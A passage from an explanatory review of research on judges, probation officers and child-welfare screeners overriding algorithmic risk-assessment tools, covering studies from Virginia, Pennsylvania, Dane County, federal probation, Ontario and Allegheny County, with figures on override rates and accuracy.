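Judges responded to the tool by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, with a sharp difference at the cutoff. But the two changes roughly cancelled out. Stevenson and Doleac's earlier brief puts the share of defendants diverted at 34% before the tool and 33% after it, so the programme, which was intended to send fewer people to prison, mostly changed who was sent.

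The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people whom the tool recommended diverting, overriding about 60% of those recommendations. Judges must also have diverted many people whom the tool had not recommended. For example, if the tool had recommended diversion for half of all defendants, and 40% were the average rather than the median, an overall diversion rate of 33% would mean that judges diverted about 26% of the other defendants. They would then have overridden the tool in both directions, but more than twice as often to be harsher.

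One possible reason for the harsher overrides is that the judge's area lacks suitable programmes for diversion. Garrett and Monahan call this the treatment-resource hypothesis. A judge may agree that a woman addicted to heroin belongs in treatment but have no local clinic to send her to. The override is reasonable in her case, but it makes her sentence depend on where she lives. Since the judge already agrees with the recommendation, training judges to trust the tool would not help her, though paying for a clinic might. Resources are unlikely to explain all of the variation, because judges also differ in how well they understand the tool and what they think of it.

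### Young offenders and the limits of prediction

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, although imprisoning high-risk people in place of low-risk people should in theory have done so. Judges used the scores less over time. They also overrode the tool to be lenient towards young people, which removed much of its expected benefit.

Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it adds heavily to the risk score. But judges have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame. If a man of 19 and a man of 45 are convicted of the same theft and have the same short record, the tool might recommend diversion only for the older man. A judge who diverts both has overridden the tool for the younger man, and may still accept that he is more likely to steal again.

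This judge's decision is less consistent than the tool's if consistency means treating people with the same risk alike, but more consistent if it means treating people who are equally to blame alike, since the younger man is no guiltier than the older one. *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss's study of judges, notes in its summary of the Virginia research that young people's sentences would have become longer if judges had followed every recommendation.

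Stevenson and Doleac add that researchers who compare judges with algorithms often count such leniency as a prediction error, so some earlier studies may have exaggerated how badly judges predict.

Judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same score. Some of the difference could reflect facts about the offences that the tool did not record. But race is harder to defend as a reason to depart from the score because, unlike youth, it has no accepted place in deciding how much someone is to blame. The discretion that lets judges correct the score for a defendant's youth also lets them take race into account.

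### Pennsylvania judges who ignored the tool

Pennsylvania judges had so little interest in a sentencing tool that the question of when to override it hardly arose. The state's sentencing commission introduced the tool in July 2020, after ten years of work and more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions. Critics feared that it would worsen racial disparities. An early version showed judges the person's risk score and how it compared with other people's, but the commission removed both in response to the objections.

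The final version scored people from 0 to 18 and placed them in a low, typical or high category, but judges saw neither the score nor the category. The sentencing form displayed "Additional Information" for anyone in the low or high category and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was a recommendation to order a pre-sentence report, a probation officer's account of the person's background, which might help the judge decide on an unusual sentence. Judges in some counties ordered these reports much more often than judges in others, and the commission hoped this difference would shrink.

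Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two judges regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could remember it ever affecting their decision to order a report. Some did not know the tool existed, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that it was in use. The sample was small, and only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but those who agreed were probably more interested in risk tools than most. The commission's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

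Pruss concludes that the main problem was the recommendation itself rather than algorithm aversion. Judges had settled habits about when to order reports, and in many counties the reports contained little that they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Several judges did dislike the idea of a formula for sentencing, and nine mentioned that judges don't want anyone telling them what to do, though none of the nine thought this applied to them. But most judges also reported following the state's sentencing guidelines and wanted more data, and some were enthusiastic about other risk tools.

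Following the recommendation could also have harmed the people it was supposed to help. A report could take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant in custody might spend that time in jail waiting for a sentence that would otherwise have been short. One judge refused to keep a defendant there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Avoiding that delay is a sound reason to override, and no risk score takes the delay into account.

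Readers could learn almost nothing about these judges from a count of their overrides. In a court where judges ordered a report in every trial case, they would appear to follow all of the tool's recommendations in those cases, while judges who never ordered one in another court would have an override rate of 100%. Yet judges in both courts might never have looked at the box on the form, and the difference between the courts, which the tool was meant to reduce, would be unchanged.

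## Whether judges' overrides improve bail decisions

Judges in Kentucky differed so much in how often they followed the state's recommendations that some of them were probably making mistakes. To identify those judges, researchers would need to know how defendants would have behaved under a different decision. Researchers have since estimated this for bail in two places, using assignments that depended on chance. In a large mid-Atlantic city, the duty schedule determined which judge a defendant faced. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the last digit of the case number determined whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation.

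### Judges and the tool at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. About 16% of defendants scored a 6 for new arrest, which led to a recommendation to detain. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

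Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations. These figures are based on whether the defendant went free, so a defendant who stayed in jail because he could not pay bail counts as detained.

This city's law let judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. Researchers can therefore fairly evaluate the decisions as predictions, unlike Virginia's sentences.

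A judge might override the tool because she accepts more risk than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests her skill at prediction. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate if the tool had released the same number

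In a hypothetical example, a judge releases 80 of 100 people, and 14 of them (17.5%) miss court or are arrested again. If she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, 12 (15%) would have done so, so her discretion raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Another judge releases the 90 people with the lowest scores, although the tool recommends releasing only 80. She overrides ten recommendations, but her effect on this measure is zero because she ranks people exactly as the tool does.

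### What detained people would have done

The selective labels problem affects the second half of the formula, because some of the 80 people with the lowest scores were in jail.

Angelova and colleagues filled this gap by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since the rota gave similar mixes of defendants to judges who worked the same kinds of shift. For defendants with scores below a given cutoff, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates what the misconduct rate would have been if judges had followed the tool and released everyone below that cutoff.

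The line reached 13.8% for the people the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating the calculation at other cutoffs gave a misconduct rate for the tool at every release rate the judges used.

The method assumes that the line continues straight beyond the most lenient judges. For people with low scores, the line barely needs extending, because at least one judge usually released all of them. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the tool was still at least 87%. If they had not used the rota, similar assumptions would have allowed any share from 0% to 98%.

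### Most judges did worse than the tool

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and that judges' discretion raised misconduct among released people by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The actual rate was 15.9%, so following the tool would have lowered it to about 13.5% with just as many people released. The 2025 journal version has the same 90% figure.

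About 69% of the judges also did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. This finding is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends heavily on the 14.7% estimate for all defendants, which is only a little below the judges' 15.9%.

The misconduct rate in that comparison covers only released defendants, which is why the comparison implies that the city could have lowered the rate by releasing everyone. Judges released 83% of defendants, and misconduct occurred in about 13 of every 100 cases overall. Releasing everyone would have freed the other 17 people but raised the number of cases with misconduct to almost 15.

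The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. The standard error is 6 points, so the estimate doesn't quite rule out zero. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also caution that 62 judges is a small sample. Still, differences in skill seem to be real, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

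Angelova and colleagues also weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, in case judges had looked unskilled because they cared more about violent crime than about missed hearings. With this weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. The share was at least 74% in every group of defendants the researchers examined separately, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

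### What the better judges did differently

To study the judges' habits, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. The low-skill group contains judges who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool. The high-skill group contains everyone else, including some judges whose performance was uncertain. The high-skill group's average misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the tool's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher.

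The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores, so an auditor could not have told them apart by their override rates alone. Both groups also gave similar weight to the facts the tool used, such as whether the defendant was on probation.

The high-skill and low-skill judges seem to differ in how they used information the tool lacked. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts available to the tool, and estimated what would have happened if the judges had always decided as predicted. The high-skill judges did better than their predicted decisions would have, and the low-skill judges did worse. When the high-skill judges departed from the predictions, they apparently drew on relevant facts missing from the tool, while the low-skill judges' departures were mostly noise.

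Some of the mistakes are visible in the written reports. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, or for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community, even though both of these predicted misconduct.

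But such habits explain little of the gap. Predictable use of the tool's own inputs accounts for 0.7 points of the low-skill judges' 3.5-point gap, and adding the other facts in the reports raises this to only 1.0. Teaching judges to ignore out-of-state addresses would probably not make many of them good predictors.

Low-skill judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a person arrested for homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over their next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. The effect had worn off by the fourth shift, and the misconduct rate among released people did not noticeably improve. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants.

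Among defendants with similar scores, low-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than high-skill judges. The reports did not cover defendants' finances, so bail could free a risky person with savings and hold a harmless one without any. High-skill judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges also put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

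If release conditions such as supervision or treatment help people stay out of trouble, some of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from those conditions rather than from choosing the right people to release. A court could then get part of the benefit by offering the same help to everyone the tool recommends releasing.

### The Dane County trial

Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had the tool with the tool alone, so their study doesn't show how those judges would have decided without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County trial, which compared judges' decisions with and without the tool. Clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every eligible case, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout contained the scores, the recommendation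 and the facts behind them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the person's job and family from the defence.

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first paper used 1,891 cases from its first year and followed each for 12 months. These are the judges' decisions, as Ben-Michael and colleagues later tabulated them:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
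|---|---:|---:|
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Judges who saw the recommendation moved closer to it, making some decisions harsher and others more lenient, and these changes nearly cancelled out. Imai and colleagues therefore found little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

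Decisions could improve without changing the total if the right people now received bail. Imai and colleagues divided defendants into three groups. "Safe" defendants would behave and "risky" ones would misbehave whatever the judge decided, while "preventable" ones would misbehave unless the judge made a strict decision. A helpful tool should make judges more lenient with safe defendants and stricter with preventable ones.

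Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, so Imai and colleagues estimated it from recorded characteristics. They assumed that the judge knew nothing else relevant to both the decision and the person's behaviour. The police accounts make that doubtful, so they also tested how sensitive their results were to hidden information. They found tentative signs that the tool made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards risky men, which widened an existing gap between the sexes. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

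### Counting errors without seeing all of them

Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalyzed these cases with a method that needs weaker assumptions. They count two kinds of error. A wrongful release occurs when someone released on a signature bond commits a crime or misses court. Needless bail is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond.

Nobody can count needless bails directly, but the trial reveals how their number changed. These are Imai and colleagues' figures for new crime:

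| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The case number decided which column each person went into, so both columns should contain the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. Each of those people received either a signature bond, which was correct, or a needless bail. Correct signature bonds were 0.7 percentage points more common when the judge saw the recommendation, so needless bails must have been 0.7 points less common. Wrongful releases were also 1.1 points less common, so total errors were about 1.7 points lower, calculated from unrounded figures.

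This simple estimate has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and likewise found no significant improvement for new crime, violent crime or missed court dates. They also looked separately at the cases where the tool recommended cash bail and those where it didn't, and found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation made judges better at choosing when to override it.

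The calculation relies on the assumption that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if a defendant learned of a bad score and behaved differently because of it. According to the trial's final report, the lawyers on both sides also received the printout, so some defendants may have heard about it, but it seems unlikely that many changed their behaviour.

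### The judge against the tool alone

The tool decided no cases in Dane County, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare judges with it. Where judge and tool agreed, they made the same errors, so those cases don't affect the comparison. Where the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the defendant's behaviour shows whether the judge was right to override the tool. In about 8% of all cases, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. The researchers considered the best and worst these defendants might have done, and so obtained a range for the difference between judge and tool.

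The tool alone would have imposed needless bail considerably more often than the judge, especially on non-white defendants, without a significant difference in wrongful releases. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges deciding without it set bail in 25%. Only about 6% of defendants went on to commit a violent crime, so most of the extra bail would have been unnecessary as a precaution against violence. Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, made recommendations that were too harsh in the same way when given the tool's inputs.

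Whether the judge is better overall depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues measure the total loss as

loss = share of wrongful releases + c × share of needless bails

where c is the cost of a needless bail relative to a wrongful release. If the concern is violent crime, judges were better whenever c was at least 0.35. In other words, the data favour the judge unless a violent crime is more than about three times as bad as a needless bail. For missed court dates, c had to be at least 1.63, so a needless bail had to be worse than a missed hearing.

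Below those values, the data are inconclusive. Many people would consider a violent crime far more than three times as bad as a needless bail, and by that weighting the trial does not establish that judges did better than the tool. But the results did not favour the tool either, at any value of c from 0.01 to 100.

This result need not contradict Angelova and colleagues', because the two studies test different things. Angelova and colleagues asked whether the tool ranked people better than judges did, and adjusted its cutoff to match each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Dane County's recommendations using the county's own cutoff. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail too often if its designers set the cutoff too low. Judges would then improve on its recommendations by being more lenient, even if they were worse than the tool at telling who was risky.

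In that case, Dane County could have moved the cutoff instead of relying on judges to correct it. The benefit would have depended on how well the scores separated risky people from safe ones.

### The final results

Griffin, Danser and colleagues reported the full trial to the county in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. By then they doubted that the scores were good at predicting who would miss court. People with high scores for the risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores.

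The tool affected judges' decisions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it wasn't. Most of that difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less. But 28% of people in the group with the printout committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, and that difference could easily be chance. The tool also didn't significantly change violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

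Griffin and colleagues' other explanation is that bail made little difference to defendants' behaviour. They estimate, for example, that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented little misconduct, though they could still have spared many people needless bail.

This also weakens the earlier comparison of errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, even if that person would also misbehave after paying bail. In those cases, the "correct" decision makes people pay or spend time in jail without preventing any misconduct. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out what happens under bail, because including it would require stronger assumptions.

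Their analysis appeared after Griffin and colleagues' report but used the early data, about 40% of the trial's cases. They present it as an illustration of the method. The comparison of judges with the tool alone could therefore change if someone repeats it on the full trial.

The county expanded its use of the printout before it had any of these results. From 3 January 2020, it gave judges the printout in every eligible case where the defendant was in custody, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

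Individual cases are a poor guide to whether a bail decision was right. PBS Wisconsin describes a man with several misdemeanour charges and one earlier missed hearing, whose release the court official called a "close call". The official followed the tool's recommendation of a signature bond. Two months later, the man came to court with his family and had no new offences, so the decision looked right. Just over two months after that, he broke his promise to the court.

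### Skilled judges behind a poor average

The Dane County analyses treat everyone who made the bail decisions as a single judge. If the tool improved one judge's decisions and worsened another's, the effects could cancel out and the trial would show no change. Angelova and colleagues' average of 2.4 points could also arise in different ways. In a hypothetical court of ten judges with equal caseloads, all ten might raise misconduct by 2.4 points, or nine might raise it by 3 points while the tenth lowers it by 3.

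In the first court, banning overrides would improve every judge's results. In the second, it would improve the average by the same amount, but people who came before the tenth judge would get worse decisions. The better policy there would restrict overrides by the other nine judges and still allow the tenth to override.

Angelova and colleagues estimated that about one judge in ten beat the tool, but their results for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were highly skilled. The only characteristic that did was a career in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but a court could hardly take away their discretion for that reason.

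Angelova and colleagues suggest instead that designers add the facts skilled judges rely on to the tool, to improve the recommendations every judge receives. This would work for facts that someone can record consistently, such as a diagnosis or a defendant's income, but it would not capture a skilled judge's ability to recognise an unusual fact that no one thought to put on the form.

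## Probation officers whose overrides need a supervisor's approval

Federal probation officers in the United States need a supervisor's approval to override a tool, unlike bail judges, who can do so on their own authority. The officers' overrides are also easier to check, because the people they assess live in the community and researchers can see whether police arrest them again, whatever level of supervision the officer chose. This removes most of the selective labels problem. Another difficulty is that an override changes how closely an officer watches someone, which may change how the person behaves.

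### How federal probation sets a supervision level

Officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to assess people on probation or on supervised release after prison. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018) states that the tool's purpose is to make supervision more effective and efficient. The officer scores 15 items on criminal history, education and work, substance abuse, social networks and attitudes. A total of 0 to 5 points means low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 to 18 high. The risk level serves as the recommendation for how intensively the officer should supervise the person.

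An officer who thinks the score misjudges someone can propose a different level. The courts' policy, as it stood in 2014, listed four grounds: a sex offence, persistent violence, severe mental illness, and youth combined with a long criminal record. Any other reason counted as discretionary, and the officer had to justify it fully in writing. A supervising officer had to approve every override, and overrides were supposed to be fairly rare. These rules resemble the ones Steinhart wanted for juvenile detention and require much more than Kentucky's two-word explanations.

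The policy treated people with sex offences differently. It recommended starting them at the highest level while the officer investigated, then moving down anyone who turned out to be less dangerous.

### Almost all the overrides were harsher

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined the first assessments of 259,571 people between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the tool for 27,480 people (10.6%), and about 99% of those overrides raised the risk level. The figures imply that officers raised the level for about 11.5% of the people whose level could go up and lowered it for about 0.1% of those whose level could go down. Officers lowered the level for 33 of the roughly 22,000 people rated high risk.

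Overrides moved another 17,001 people into the high-risk level, making it about three-quarters larger. An override rate near 10% can therefore greatly change how officers spend their time.

People whose current conviction was for a sex offence made up 3% of the sample but accounted for 26% of the overrides. Officers used the sex-offence ground 12,321 times, and in 93% of those cases they chose the highest level. They also made 13,228 discretionary overrides, which usually raised the person by one level.

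Substance abuse was the most common reason for a discretionary override (25%), followed by mental health (14%). More than half of the reasons concerned factors the PCRA already scores, a problem Cohen and colleagues call double-counting. An officer who raises a man's risk level because of a drug problem that already added to his score counts the problem twice. The officer could still be right if the tool gives drug problems too little weight, but he would need evidence of that. Other reasons, such as electronic location monitoring, seem to reflect the officer's workload more than the person's risk.

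### Accuracy before and after the overrides

The usual measure of accuracy in this research is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, with ties counting as half.

Suppose Ann (moderate) and Bob (low/moderate) reoffend, while Carl (low/moderate) and Dan (low) do not. Ann ranks above both Carl and Dan, and Bob ranks above Dan but ties with Carl. The AUC is 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. If an officer moves all four to the high level, every comparison is a tie and the AUC falls to 0.5, no better than chance.

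Cohen and colleagues calculated the AUC for arrests within two years among the people whose levels officers had changed:

| Ground for the override | People | AUC of original level | AUC after override |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other listed grounds | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Accuracy fell in every group, but the steep fall for sex offences is largely due to ties, as in the example. Putting nearly everyone at the same risk level would bring the AUC close to 0.5 even if the whole group were dangerous.

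A more informative test is whether people whom officers moved to a higher risk level reoffended as often as others at that level. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) makes this comparison for 58,524 assessments from the first part of the same period. The table gives the share of people arrested within a year.

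| Tool's rating | Any arrest: level unchanged | Any arrest: raised to high | Violent arrest: level unchanged | Violent arrest: raised to high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| High | 32.0% | – | 8.7% | – |

People whom officers raised to high risk were arrested at rates similar to those of others with their original rating. People raised from low to high had a 4.2% arrest rate, compared with 32% among people the tool had rated high.

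One objection is that the overrides may have worked. Perhaps the people whose level officers raised really were riskier, and the extra attention kept them out of trouble. Officers contacted low-risk people they had raised to the highest level, or people who knew them, 3.1 times a month, compared with 1.1 times for low-risk people whose level stayed the same. Treatment paid for by the probation office was also much more common after an override.

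The 2020 study rejects this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both figures cover the same people, so they would match however well supervision worked. A stronger objection is that supervision would have had to cancel the extra risk almost exactly at three different levels. More likely, most of the people officers moved up were no riskier than their scores suggested, and closer supervision did little to reduce arrests. A trial that randomly approved or denied some borderline requests could test this directly.

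Supervisors had approved all of these overrides, but their approval didn't ensure that the overrides improved prediction. They may have rejected worse ones, which the counts would not include. A supervisor mostly sees the officer's argument. In San Luis Obispo County, for example, the *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual* has the officer email a justification and a recommended level for the supervisor to review. The supervisor may also share the officer's fear of blame if someone on light supervision commits a serious crime.

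### Canadian studies and the exceptions

Canadian researchers have found much the same with the Level of Service inventories, a set of tools that score criminal history and other factors such as work, family and friends. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) studied 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases and raised the risk level in 94.1% of those. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

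Canadian studies also found more overrides for sex offences. In an earlier Ontario study by Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, staff overrode the tool for 35.1% of people convicted of sex offences and 15.1% of others. In a smaller study of young people by Schmidt and colleagues, which Cohen and colleagues summarise, the rates were 74% and 41.6%. Both studies found that overrides made predictions less accurate, including predictions of sexual reoffending.

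*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. In studies that analysed overridden cases separately, the average AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it. The review concludes that overrides do not improve prediction and in many cases appear to make it worse.

Some of these researchers had a stake in the tools. Several worked for the office that developed the PCRA, and Wormith received royalties from one of the Level of Service inventories. But the pattern appears across several tools, and the central comparison uses arrest records rather than opinions of the tools.

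A few results are less unfavourable to overrides. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, also summarised by Cohen and colleagues, the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. The master's thesis behind the 2021 Ontario paper, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), found that adjusted levels predicted sexual reoffending slightly better than unadjusted levels among people convicted of violent or sexual offences. That difference was not significant either, and the adjusted levels were significantly worse at predicting other kinds of reoffending.

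The rare lenient overrides in the federal system may also have been better judged than the harsh ones. Officers lowered 175 people to the low level, and 9.7% of them were arrested within two years. Among everyone with an override, the rate was 7.0% for people originally rated low and 18.7% for those originally rated low/moderate. The 175 people's arrest rate was thus closer to that of the group they joined than to that of the group most of them had left, though it rests on only about 17 arrests. Officers may ask for leniency only for an unusually good reason, such as when a high-scoring person is physically incapacitated. But lenient overrides don't always help. In a Quebec study by Guay and Parent, staff lowered 144 people and raised 93, and accuracy among the overridden cases still fell.

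### What a ceiling on overrides does

For juvenile detention, Steinhart adds a numerical limit to the supervisor's approval: staff should detain no more than 15 to 20% of the children the tool recommends releasing. He calls for repairs at 25%. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 20 children and release for 100. If staff detain 30 of those 100, the county holds 50 children, most of them because of an override. The tool's cutoff no longer determines how many children the county detains, and a child's chances of being detained again depend heavily on who is on duty. Even at 15%, overrides would account for 15 of the 35 children in detention.

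Developers of adult tools suggest lower ceilings. The manual for one Level of Service inventory says that staff should override fewer than 10% of cases, according to *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, a guide from the inventory's publisher, MHS. Cohen and colleagues also cite a suggested limit of 2 to 3%. These figures cover overrides in both directions as a share of all assessments, so they are not directly comparable with Steinhart's. Cohen and colleagues regard all of them as developers' suggestions and call for research into the ideal rate. Federal officers' override rate was just above the 10% limit, and well within Steinhart's limit by his method of counting, but their overrides still made prediction worse.

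A ceiling on overrides gives officers a reason to drop weak requests, such as those based on factors the tool has already scored, but also a reason to get the same result without an override. On Virginia's juvenile scale, secure detention starts at 15 points. An intake worker who wants to detain a child with 13 could request an override or add two points by treating the alleged offence as more serious. Adding the points would be recorded as agreement with the tool, and would corrupt the records that researchers need to check the tool's accuracy.

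Cohen and colleagues warn that if the courts banned overrides, probation officers might manipulate scores in this way, or might leave the assigned level unchanged and supervise the person more closely anyway. They therefore recommend keeping overrides but using them sparingly. A strict limit on overrides could have similar effects. Managers close to the limit might also refuse a well-founded request, or save their remaining overrides for the cases most likely to get them blamed. At ICE, managers lowered the override rate by changing the tool's recommendations to match what supervisors were already deciding.

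### Unlikely but severe harm

The 2020 federal study counts any new arrest, whether for shoplifting or murder, but officers may worry more about some crimes than others. For example, the tool would correctly rate a 50-year-old man with a steady job and one conviction, for abusing a child, as low risk because he is unlikely to be arrested for anything. But if his officer considers another case of abuse a hundred times as bad as a theft, a 1% chance of abuse matters as much to her as a certain theft, and she may want to supervise him closely.

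Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, studied 15,744 people in Quebec, where staff overrode the tool in 4.1% of cases. According to MHS's summary of the results, staff were ten times as likely to raise the risk level of low-risk people who had committed a violent or sexual crime and showed a hostile or controlling attitude. Frechette and Lussier attribute this to a gap between predicting risk and managing it. An officer may have to record someone as a higher risk to get him closer supervision.

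Such an override can reduce severe harm only if closer supervision prevents some of it, and it works best if officers can tell who is most likely to cause it. The evidence for either is weak. In the federal figures, people whom officers raised to the highest level were arrested for violence at about the same rate as others with the same original rating. If they were no more dangerous than average for their rating, and closer supervision prevented much violence, their arrest rate should have been lower. Overrides do not seem to do better for sexual crimes alone. *Years of Predicting Dangerously* reviews five studies that tested adjusted scores against sexual reoffending, and none showed that the adjustments improved accuracy.

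These tests could still miss a small benefit. A violent arrest rate of 0.6% among the 1,272 people raised from low to high is about eight people, and the federal measure combines sexual assault with robbery and other violence. Some sexual crimes also never lead to an arrest. But the extra supervision certainly took time. These people received nearly three times as many contacts as ordinary low-risk cases, which left less time for people much more likely to reoffend.

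An agency can take severe harm into account without raising someone's general risk level. In mid-2017 the federal system added a separate assessment of violence to the PCRA. It later changed its policy on people convicted of sex offences, after research found that the tool predicted their reoffending and that police rearrested many of them less often than others on supervision. Officers now have to complete a thorough background investigation before they assign these people a supervision level, instead of starting them at the highest one.

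## Child-protection screeners and wrong scores in Allegheny County

Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also need a supervisor's approval to override some of a tool's recommendations. For about a year and a half after the county began using the tool in August 2016, a software fault gave some families the wrong score, so researchers could check whether staff followed mistaken scores, which an override rate does not show.

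### From a phone call to a score

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline about a boy who keeps coming to school hungry. State law requires the county to investigate reports of bodily injury or sexual abuse, but the county can choose whether to investigate a report like this one. A screener takes the call, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives the family a score from 1 to 20, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

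The tool's first version used county records on matters such as earlier child-welfare cases, crime, mental health treatment and welfare benefits to make two predictions about each child. It estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years and the chance that the child would enter foster care in that time. The software converted each prediction to a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score for any child on the call.

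If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case as a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. A supervisor could still override the flag by documenting a reason. Other cases had a score but no formal recommendation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 66% of the flagged cases and overrode the flag in the other 34%. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports a lower override rate, 21% of children. But it uses corrected scores, so its count includes some children whose cases should have had a flag but didn't.

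### How decisions changed when the tool arrived

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions made before the tool was introduced, from January 2015 to July 2016, with decisions made afterward, up to December 2017. The county investigated about 45% of cases in both periods, probably because it investigates as many as its staff can handle, but the mix of cases changed. Among cases whose records justified a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, with a sharp jump in the month the tool arrived.

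The investigations also seem to have been better chosen. The county opened a case for the family after 21% of them, up from 18%, and linked another 23% to a case already open, up from 19%.

### Two families with the same score

When the software looked up a family's history, it sometimes returned a zero where the true figure was higher. This fault made the family look less risky. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score on the screen with the score the same model later produced from the correct records. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, and only 10% were off by more than five points.

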